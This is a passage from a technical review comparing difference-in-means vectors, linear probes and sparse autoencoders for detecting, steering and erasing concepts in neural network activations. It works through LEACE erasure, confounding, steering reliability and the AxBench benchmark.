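where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. In the two-neuron example, the weight on neuron 2 is −0.8 times the weight on neuron 1 when λ is 0, −0.44 times when λ is 1, and −0.09 times when λ is 10. A very strong penalty turns the probe into difference-in-means. A comparison between "a probe" and difference-in-means can therefore depend heavily on how the researcher set λ.

Marks and Tegmark use both directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Their mass-mean probe scores an activation h by wᵀh. A second version corrects for Σ, the covariance within the groups, and scores h by wᵀΣ⁻¹h. This version is a linear discriminant, and they intend it for data from the same distribution as the training data. They report that mass-mean probing identifies truth directions better than other linear probes.

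Restricting the correction in this way makes sense because cancelling noise works only as long as the noise keeps its structure. Suppose that on new texts the two neurons have the same variances but their noise is no longer correlated. Difference-in-means still has an AUROC of 0.90, while the old discriminant falls from 0.98 to 0.84. If the correlation changes sign, the discriminant falls to 0.77. In a 2023 blog post for EleutherAI, Nora Belrose mentions two papers, including Marks and Tegmark's, that found difference-in-means to be particularly robust when the data change. She leaves the explanation open, and changes in the noise could be part of it.

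### Concept vectors from patterns

Concept activation vectors are usually the weights of a trained classifier, so they are usually filters. Nicolson and colleagues write that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, but high accuracy doesn't show that the weights point along the concept.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting each neuron's activation from the label, instead of the label from the activations. With a yes-or-no label, the least-squares slope for each neuron is its mean activation on the positives minus its mean on the negatives, so the paper's pattern-based vector is the difference in means. The paper also proves that multiplying a neuron's activation by γ multiplies its entry in this vector by γ, but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by γ.

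To test the vectors, they inserted concepts into images. They put timestamps on some images of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated artificial birds with interchangeable parts. Each image with the concept had a counterpart without it, and they took the difference between the two activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than vectors from a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, although the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

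This test favours difference-in-means because the true direction it uses, the average of the paired differences, is itself a difference in means. The result mainly shows that unpaired images can approximate that direction. A researcher who defined the true direction as the one that later layers use might get a different answer.

Two other tests have less of this problem. In the first, each class of artificial bird had one defining part and the other parts were random, so an accurate image model had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues computed a standard sensitivity score, the share of images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the output for the class. A score of 0.5 indicates no sensitivity, and the scores furthest from it are 0 and 1. The pattern-based vectors reached the maximum distance from 0.5 in all three image models, while the classifier-based vectors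 reached it in only one.

In the second test, they used the vectors to repair models that had learned to rely on timestamps or other artefacts. They continued training each model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the vector. In VGG16, the share of an attribution map that fell on the timestamp was 0.62 before the repair. It dropped to 0.54–0.60 with vectors from four kinds of classifier weights, and to 0.26 with the pattern-based vector. For real plasters on the skin, the shares were 0.51, 0.43–0.50 and 0.31.

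The repair sometimes had a drawback. In another model, ResNet18, the pattern-based vector raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 when every image had a timestamp, while the other vectors raised it to at most 0.60. But it lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76, while the others kept it at 0.82 or above. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did better than the pattern-based vector (0.74 against 0.67). The pattern-based vector seems to remove more of the artefact, but sometimes also something useful that goes with it. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

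### Editing without knowing how the model reads the concept

Belrose's blog post gives a theoretical reason to use difference-in-means for steering. Suppose that the model reads some concept from an activation h through a linear score

η(h) = β · h + α

where β and α are unknown. The researcher has labels for a concept that may not be quite the one the model uses. For example, their labels for truth may reflect common misconceptions. The main assumption is weak: under a suitable loss, the model's score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant would. The loss must be convex and must not increase as the score moves in the correct direction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies.

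Under these assumptions, β · w must be positive. Suppose it were zero or negative. Then the positives' average score would be no higher than the negatives'. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with its group's average could not increase the expected loss. Replacing both averages with the overall average could not increase it either, since this would raise the positives' score and lower the negatives', or leave both unchanged. A constant score would therefore do at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

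Adding a positive multiple of w to the activation therefore always raises η. Belrose shows that no other direction has this guarantee, because if a steering direction has any component perpendicular to w, adding it will lower η for some β that satisfies the assumptions.

In the two-neuron example, let β be (1, 2). It detects the concept with an AUROC of only about 0.67, but when suitably scaled it still does better than a constant. A step of length 1 along w raises the score by 1, while the same step along the discriminant lowers it by 0.47. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues in AxBench that linear probes detect concepts well but steer badly, although the theorem alone doesn't show that this effect is the cause.

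The theorem doesn't guarantee that w is the best direction for a particular model. If the later layers read the concept with β = (5, −4), which is the discriminant's direction, a step of length 1 raises the score by 5 along w and by 6.4 along the discriminant. Training plausibly favours readouts that cancel noise, so the worst case may be too pessimistic. But a researcher usually doesn't know β, and an estimate from a small contrast set may cancel noise that the model doesn't cancel.

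The guarantee also covers only the sign of the change. The assumptions allow readouts that respond very weakly, so the effect can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the model reads the concept nonlinearly, or doesn't use it at this layer, the theorem gives no guarantee about the output. It also assumes the true group means are known, but researchers have to estimate them.

### Erasing a concept

The same argument shows that an edit to the activations erases a concept, as far as linear probes can detect, if and only if it makes the two group means equal. When the means are equal, β · w is zero for every β, so no linear probe can do better than a constant. If any difference remains, a probe along that difference can do better.

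In the two-neuron example, ablating the direction of w fixes neuron 1 at a constant, so a linear probe can no longer detect the concept. Ablating the direction of the discriminant, the best detector, does not fully remove the concept. It leaves a mean difference of about (0.78, 0.98), and a new probe can still reach an AUROC of about 0.72.

Ablating w can destroy more than necessary, though. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the linear edit that equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, it replaces h with

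h′ = h − w · [v · (h − μ)] / (v · w)

where v is the discriminant and μ is the overall mean. LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept is present and then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, neuron 2 stays as it was and neuron 1 becomes its own mean plus 0.8 times neuron 2's deviation from its mean. Neuron 1 thus keeps the part of the noise that neuron 2 can predict. With equally large groups, the average squared change is 1.45, compared with 2.25 for ablating w.

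The edit is even simpler if every input's label is available. A follow-up post from EleutherAI derives a version that shifts each group by a multiple of w so that both group means equal the overall mean. In the example with equal groups, it subtracts (1, 0) from every positive and adds (1, 0) to every negative.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tested erasure on held-out data with three language models and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. In each round, they fitted the edit on 120 examples, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested the probe on a further 40. The probes' average AUROC was 0.928 without an edit and 0.730 after LEACE removed one direction. Removing a random direction left it at 0.927.

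An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, ablates its direction and repeats with a new probe. After removing 20 directions, it had still erased slightly less (AUROC 0.752) than LEACE did by removing one. This is what the two-neuron example would suggest, since each ablated filter can leave part of the mean difference behind.

LEACE's 0.730 is well above 0.5. Its guarantee applies to the means used to fit the edit, and 120 examples are probably too few to estimate the mean difference precisely in activations with thousands of numbers. Razdan and Balamurugan also tested a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. It left the AUROC at 0.928, because a new linear probe can undo any invertible linear edit by changing its weights. They generated no text after these edits, so the experiment measures what a probe can detect, not whether the models' behaviour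 would change.

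## When a difference in means points at the wrong thing

A difference in means includes everything that differs on average between the positive and negative examples, including differences other than the concept. It misses the concept if the network encodes it but both groups have the same average. With few examples, the estimated averages can also be far from the true ones.

### Confounding

Suppose that 90% of the positives but only 10% of the negatives are long texts. Length is then a confound, meaning a property that differs between the groups without being part of the concept. If the concept adds a vector C to the activation and length adds a vector L, the result is

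w = C + (0.9 − 0.1)L = C + 0.8L.

Let C have norm 1, and let L have norm 3 and be at right angles to C. Then the norm of w is √(1 + 2.4²) = 2.6. The cosine between w and C is 1/2.6, or about 0.38, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine between w and L is 0.92, so w mostly detects length.

Held-out texts from the same source wouldn't reveal this problem. The concept raises the score by 1, and length raises it by 7.2. If nothing else varies, the AUROC is 0.99 on new texts with the same length imbalance, 0.75 if half the texts in each group are long, and 0.19 if the imbalance is reversed.

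In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how well the confound alone would separate the two groups. For a yes-or-no property, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the property's shares in the two groups, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 here. They also compute AUROC within each subgroup. Among long texts alone, a detector that only tells long texts from short ones would score 0.5.

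Researchers can fix this by matching the groups on length. If both groups contain the same share of long texts, the two contributions of L cancel and w = C. A researcher who doesn't want to discard texts can compute one difference among the long texts and another among the short ones, then average them. This requires some long negatives and some short positives, because if every positive is long and every negative is short, the data can't separate the concept from length.

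Matched pairs reduce confounding by content, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes, but they can introduce other confounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction computed from prompts that contrast a young woman with an old man. Adding this direction to a prompt changes both age and gender, so the pairs need to be balanced for gender. Authorship can also be a confound, as in AxBench, where the positive and negative examples had different authors.

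In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with the natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They tested a variant of difference-in-means that subtracts the average of all the concepts' means instead of a single negative mean. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data, where the steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

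Xenos and colleagues also propose a filter that, unlike that repair, doesn't need topic labels. It keeps the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target concept's activations are large and those of other concepts are small. With the filter, the skewed data lowered the score by only 12%. On the ordinary AxBench data, adding the filter to plain difference-in-means raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models. However, the filter uses activations from other concepts, which plain difference-in-means doesn't have. Its full version also has two extra settings, which the researchers tuned for each concept. The filter would still keep a confound that appears only in the positive examples, because it can't distinguish that confound from the concept.

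Sometimes the confound is another concept the researcher wants to study. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in pictures of men. The differences in means for the two concepts point in similar directions, and adding the necktie vector to an image can also add a moustache. To separate the concepts, they trained all the vectors together with a penalty for deviating from right angles. The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal with little loss of AUROC. However, a strong penalty can also push apart concepts that the network really represents with overlapping directions. Matching the data requires no assumption about the angle.

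A linear probe fails in the same way, though not always to the same degree. If other noise in the length example has a standard deviation of 0.5 along both axes, the linear discriminant has a cosine of about 0.87 with C, compared with 0.38 for the difference in means. The discriminant gives length less weight because length also varies within each group, but still gives it some weight because length helps predict the label in these data. If length matched the label perfectly, both methods would give directions with a cosine of 0.32 with C. Nicolson and colleagues find similar entanglement in concept vectors from trained classifiers and recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected dependencies.

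Confounding comes mainly from the contrast set, but training without labels doesn't prevent it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested probe methods on texts with two features that the probes could predict, and most methods found the more salient feature instead of the one specified in the prompt.

Confounding also complicates erasure. In the length example, ablating w makes the overall group means equal, but among long texts the positives and negatives still differ by 0.92. He et al. found the same pattern in chest X-rays. After they used LEACE to erase information about whether a chest tube was present, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis.

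They also prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an edit removes the concept within each length group, so that all long texts have the mean m₁ and all short texts have the mean m₀, whatever their label. The overall means of the positives and negatives then still differ by

0.8(m₁ − m₀).

When a concept is correlated with text length, the difference in means after an edit is zero only if the edit also removes the average difference between long and short texts. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to erase everything that predicts the concept or only what still predicts it once length is known.

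### Equal means and several directions

Suppose the concept is strong opinion, and the network represents enthusiastic texts as +1, neutral texts as 0 and hostile texts as −1 on a single axis. If enthusiastic and hostile texts are equally common, their mean is 0, the same as for neutral texts. The difference in means is then zero, even though a probe that squares the activation perfectly separates strongly opinionated texts from neutral ones.

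A linear probe also fails when the group means are equal, because that is the condition for linear erasure in *LEACE* (2023). But He and colleagues point out that some linear scores can still have a high AUROC. For example, if 90% of the positives are at +1, 10% are at −9 and all the negatives are at 0, the means are equal, but sorting by the activation gives an AUROC of 0.90. Logistic regression would return a constant, because the few positives at −9 would increase the loss of any other linear score. A difference in medians would find the direction.

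The cancellation is usually partial, which makes it harder to notice. If 70% of the opinionated texts are enthusiastic, the mean difference is 0.4. The vector looks normal, but every hostile text scores lower on it than a neutral one. A neuron that responds most to one particular number can cause the same problem when the contrast is between large and small numbers.

A concept can also have several unrelated directions. Suppose a word has k senses, each of which adds a vector of length a, and these vectors are all at right angles to each other. If the senses are equally common, the difference in means w is the average of the k vectors, and its cosine with each of them is 1/√k. With noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, the standardised gap between positives and negatives along w is a/(σ√k), compared with a/σ for a word with one sense.

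If a/σ is 4, a vector for a single sense detects that sense with an AUROC of 0.998. The averaged vector w has an AUROC of 0.92 with four senses and 0.76 with sixteen. Unequal frequencies make the rare senses harder to detect. If two senses make up 90% and 10% of the positives, w has a cosine of 0.99 with the common sense and 0.11 with the rare one, which it detects with an AUROC of only about 0.62.

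Steering with an averaged vector adds a little of every sense, so it can move an activation into a region with no real positive examples. If the senses have labels, a researcher can compute one difference for each. Otherwise they can cluster the positive examples first, although the clusters may follow topics instead of senses. A nonlinear probe can detect the concept without either step, but it doesn't provide a single direction for steering.

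These problems come from describing the concept with one direction, so balancing the data or adding examples doesn't solve them, and they affect linear probes too. A probe that uses the noise structure may still detect the separate senses better.

### Too few examples

Even with a perfect contrast set, the researcher only has estimates of the two means. If the examples are independent and dimension j of the activation has a standard deviation of σⱼ within each group, the standard error of its mean difference is

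SE(wⱼ) = σⱼ √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 72 of each, this is σⱼ/6.

A dimension with a large spread can therefore dominate the direction by chance. Suppose the concept raises one dimension by exactly 1, and an unrelated dimension has a standard deviation of 20. The difference in means has a standard error of 3.3 in the unrelated dimension. An error of that size would reduce the vector's cosine with the true direction to 0.29, even if every other dimension were exactly right.

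Small errors also add up across thousands of dimensions. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

‖w‖ / √(‖w‖² + Σⱼ SE(wⱼ)²).

With few examples, sampling noise can pull the difference in means far from the true direction. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference has length 4, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.35 with 72 examples per group, 0.81 with 1,000 and 0.98 with 10,000. With 72 examples per group, the estimated direction reaches an AUROC of about 0.84 on new data, while the true direction would reach 0.998.

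Matched pairs reduce this error when the activations of the two members are positively correlated. If the correlation in dimension j is ρ, the standard error with n pairs is σⱼ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). A correlation of 0.9 would lower the error in the noisy dimension from 3.3 to about 1.05. Rescaling each dimension by its spread also helps, but the resulting vector is more a detector of the concept than a description of how the activations differ. A linear probe trained on so few examples also fits noise.

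Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures how quickly the direction settles in practice as answer pairs are added. For each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, he computed vectors from random subsets of 500 answer pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy because the subsets overlap with the full set. By the same approximation as above, a cosine of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.93 with the true direction.

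A stable direction can still be wrong, since a confounded vector also converges as the data grow. Braun found that vectors converged much faster when the prompts included instructions, one encouraging the behaviour and the other discouraging it. When the prompt included no answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets. These vectors didn't steer clearly better than the others. Part of their stability may come from the wording of the instructions, which differs in the same way in every pair.

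### Filtering the difference through sparse features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to reduce noise with an SAE. Their method, SDCV, converts each activation into SAE features and gives every feature the score

s = |ā₊ − ā₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

which is the difference between its mean activations in the two groups divided by the sum of its variances. It multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, between 10 and 100, and leaves the other features unchanged. It then converts the features back into an activation, adds the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and computes a difference in means or a linear probe as usual.

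This doesn't actually remove any noise. For difference-in-means, the new vector is

w′ = w + (m − 1) Σⱼ (ā₊ⱼ − ā₋ⱼ)dⱼ

where the sum covers the selected features and dⱼ is the decoder vector of feature j. All of w is still there, but the selected features can outweigh the rest. SDCV also wouldn't correct a confound. In the length example, a feature for long texts would probably get a high score, and SDCV would amplify it.

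Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 percentage points in steering success across six concepts. They compared SDCV with the same two methods without the SAE step, but not with steering by the SAE features alone or with other ways of reducing noise. The figures for difference-in-means show how much the share of desired answers rose compared with no steering, in percentage points:

| Concept | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with SDCV | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma with SDCV |
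|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Myopic reward | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The average gain was about 6.7 percentage points in Llama and 1 point in Gemma. The gain for corrigibility in Llama was 2 points, below the reported range. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so 2 points is a difference of one answer, and the standard error for a score near 50% is about 7 points. Most of the individual gains could be due to chance.

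SDCV also had more chances to score well by luck. For Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried 35 versions, combining seven values of k with five of m, and they don't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing among them. As a check, they amplified features outside the top k when training linear probes for three concepts. Success generally fell, though in some cases it stayed about the same. The choice of features therefore seems to matter, but the evidence that SDCV improves difference-in-means is weak for Llama and weaker for Gemma.

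### Vectors that steer some inputs the wrong way

A steering vector can work on average and still shift the model's preference the wrong way on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. They added the vector at several strengths and measured how the model's preference for that answer changed. In several datasets, the preference shifted the wrong way for almost half the inputs.

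Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the behaviour corresponded to "A" as often as "B", and to "Yes" as often as "No", yet the same vector often worked better for one letter or word than for the other. Suppose, for example, that a vector raises the preference for the intended answer by 1, but also raises the preference for "A" over "B" by 2. The total effect is +3 when "A" is the intended answer and −1 when "B" is, so the average is positive although half the inputs move the wrong way. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from w, but it can't guarantee that later layers respond to w the same way for both.

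*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by Braun and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 datasets. If the effects are normally distributed, the average effect is only about 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With the linear readout in Belrose's theorem, steering would move every input by the same amount, so these results also suggest that the model doesn't read the behaviour through one fixed linear score.

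One experiment compared seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The resulting vectors performed about equally well on average, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because each vector came from 250 examples, and vectors from the same kind of prompt had cosines above 0.99 when computed from 200 to 500 examples. The low values may be partly because some vectors came from activations just before the answer and others from activations at the answer itself.

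Steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to their average, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along that direction. Researchers can measure both on the training data before steering, but the evidence that they predict success comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

Braun's thesis adds that linear discriminants and logistic probes separated the groups even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the difference in means. This is less informative than it sounds, because he plotted the same 1,000 activations he used to fit the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier could usually separate that many activations even if they were labeled at random.

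Changing the prompt makes steering even less reliable. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with one prompt and applied them with others, such as one where the system prompt encouraged the behaviour and the user discouraged it. Vectors that worked well originally tended to keep working, but the average effect was smaller, and the vectors for several concepts generalised poorly. Steering with a probe's weights would have the same problem, since it also adds the same vector to every input.

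A newer model shows a similar loss over long conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns on five AxBench concepts, using settings chosen for the first turn. With difference-in-means, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell from 93% to 80% with their filtered vector, and from 91% to 71% when they asked for the concept in a system prompt instead.

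## The AxBench tests and the dispute over sparse autoencoders

Much of the case against sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rests on AxBench, a benchmark in which Wu and colleagues compared them with difference-in-means, linear probes, prompting and fine-tuning. Difference-in-means beat the SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Defenders of SAEs have replied that the benchmark used the wrong SAE features, or that it tested SAEs on a task they aren't meant for.

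### How the benchmark works

The concepts in AxBench come from SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, gives each feature a short description written by a language model. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Some descriptions are specific, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", could apply to almost any text.

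For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering instructions and working the concept into its answers. The Gemma model under study wrote the 72 negatives, which are ordinary answers to other instructions. Only the test set contains hard negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini. For a concept about banks and loans, a hard negative might mention a river bank.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues intervened on the model while it answered ten instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one, and calculated the score from the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean

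S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring, and two of their examples show how strict it is. When they amplified a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French, it answered correctly and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer got a 2 for the concept, a 2 for the instruction and a 1 for fluency, so its score was 1.5. When they amplified a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. That answer got a 2 for the concept but a 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0.

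An answer with no zero ratings scores between 1 and 2. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239, so about 12–24% of its answers scored above zero.

### The scores

The table shows the averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
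| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | 0.246 | – |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

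ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains a single vector for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only small additions to the model's weights. LoReFT trains small edits to the model's activations. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini rated whether each text in the detection test contained the concept. In the steering test, it wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction was placed before the user's request.

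The differences between the top three detectors aren't statistically significant. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, the order of the methods stayed much the same.

Methods that detected concepts well didn't always steer well. The linear probe detected concepts as well as difference-in-means but steered less than half as well. This fits the argument that a probe's weights partly serve to cancel noise. Tuning may also have contributed, because Wu and colleagues chose the probe's training settings based on its detection score.

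In steering, difference-in-means had a larger advantage over SAEs at the earlier layer of each model than at the later one. At the earlier layer, it scored 0.297 against 0.177 in the smaller model and 0.322 against 0.191 in the larger. At the later layer, the scores were 0.178 against 0.151 and 0.158 against 0.140. In layer 31 of the larger model, difference-in-means won on 52.2% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, which is barely above the 50% expected if the two methods were equally good.

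Both scored far below prompting, and the gap was wider in the larger model. Prompting averaged 0.71 in the 2B model and 1.07 in the 9B model, while difference-in-means averaged 0.24 in both. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, but models that follow instructions better should also be easier to steer with a prompt.

The two SAE rows differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the feature. They got the lower detection score, 0.695, with the feature whose description had supplied the concept, and the higher one, 0.917, by using the training labels to find the feature with the best AUROC. Changing the feature closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means, so most of that gap came from the descriptions rather than the contents of the dictionaries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions are partly responsible. The SAEs for the smaller model had another disadvantage,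 because their developers had trained them on a version of Gemma without instruction tuning.

### What the detection scores measure

The bag-of-words method counts how often each word occurs in a text and trains a logistic regression on the counts, using nothing from inside the model. Its AUROC of 0.914 means that it puts 8.6% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.8% for difference-in-means. In layer 31 of the larger model, the AUROCs were 0.912 for bag-of-words and 0.921 for difference-in-means. A high AUROC on AxBench is weak evidence that a method has found the model's representation of a concept, because word counts alone are enough to predict most of the labels.

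Wu and colleagues note that the word counter exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models. One such bias could be the writer's style. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so the difference in means probably includes the difference between the two models' styles, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this.

Style can't explain the whole score, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives. Suppose a detector recognises GPT-4o-mini's style perfectly and nothing else. It would rank every positive above every ordinary negative, but it could only guess between positives and hard negatives. If a share h of the test negatives are hard, its AUROC would be

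(1 − h) × 1 + h × 0.5 = 1 − h/2

or 0.83 if a third of them are hard and 0.75 if half are. Difference-in-means also seems to work without a difference in authorship. Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent wrote both sides of its own contrast sets and still reached 0.892 on ten AxBench concepts. In steering, however, a style component could do harm, because part of the vector would push Gemma towards another model's way of writing.

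Genre might be a second confound. GPT-4o-mini assigned each concept to text, code or maths, and the positives answer instructions from that genre. Wu and colleagues describe the negatives as 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths. If so, a vector for a programming concept would partly represent the difference between code and prose. But the size of the training data casts some doubt on that mix. The 36,216 examples for 500 concepts equal 72 positives per concept plus 216 shared negatives. That would fit 72 negatives for each genre, so each concept may have been compared with negatives from its own genre.

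### Why the gradient methods scored below guessing

Input times gradient's AUROC of 0.246 is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its scores must contain information about the concept. Reversing the order of the texts turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so input times gradient would score 0.754, above LAT and the SAE features chosen by description but well below the word counter. Its AUROC ranged from 0.193 to 0.330 across the four layers, so a few labelled training examples would probably have revealed that the ranking was reversed. Reversing the order would raise integrated gradients only from 0.426 to 0.574.

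The cause is probably how Wu and colleagues turned gradients into scores. They first trained a small classifier on the model's last layer to predict whether a text contains the concept. They then computed the gradient of its output with respect to each token's activation at the layer under study, added up the absolute values over all dimensions, and took the highest token score in the text. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so if one token's activation raises the classifier's output by 3 and another's lowers it by 4, the second token scores higher even though it is evidence against the concept. Wu and colleagues also don't mention multiplying by the input when they describe "input times gradient".

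This explains why the scores are poor, but not why they are systematically reversed. One possible reason is that classifiers become less sensitive as they become more certain. If the classifier's output is a probability p, computed by applying the sigmoid function to a score z, then

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 for a text with p = 0.99 and 0.24 for a text with p = 0.6, about 24 times as large. If the classifier was confident about the positives and unsure about many negatives, those negatives would get higher scores than the positives. This applies only if Wu and colleagues differentiated the probability and not z, which is unclear from their description.

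For integrated gradients, keeping the signs would have made the test nearly redundant. If all the tokens move together along the path from the reference input, the signed attributions add up to

f(x) − f(x′)

where f(x) is the classifier's output for the text and f(x′) is its output for the reference input. If f(x′) is about the same for every text, the sum ranks the texts exactly as the classifier does. The AUROC would then measure the classifier, which has labels and training, and the attribution step would add nothing.

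The setup for integrated gradients has two other weaknesses. The path starts at a reference input, the initial embedding of a space, but ends at an activation from layer 10, 20 or 31, so its starting point is a vector that the later layer might never produce. Wu and colleagues also approximated the path with 50 steps in the smaller model but only five in the larger one, to save computation. These scores have little bearing on the more common use of gradient attribution, which is ranking a model's neurons or heads by their effect on the model's own output.

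### Choosing features by their effect on the output

The first defence of SAEs is that a feature can respond to a concept without being able to produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens, from output features, which make the model write certain tokens. One input feature, in layer 8, is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model kept repeating "school", as if it had just read "primary". Amplifying an output feature for hair in layer 22 gave a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

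To find output features, they use the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to a feature's decoder vector. The 20 tokens that come out on top are the ones the feature should promote. They then run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is the probability of the best-ranked of these 20 tokens, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. This requires no examples of the concept.

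In both Gemma models, most features in the first half of the layers had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes, and few features had both a high input score and a high output score. This could explain why choosing features by AUROC improved detection so much in AxBench but didn't improve steering.

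Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and removed features with low output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all features (original AxBench run) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features (new run) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
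| Difference-in-means (original run) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (original run) | 0.602 | 0.580 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. Before they removed any features, their scores were already 1.5 times as high as in the original run in layer 20 and 2.8 times as high in layer 31. The strictest filter then multiplied the scores by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They copied the difference-in-means score from AxBench instead of measuring it again, and whatever caused the first increase might also have raised that score.

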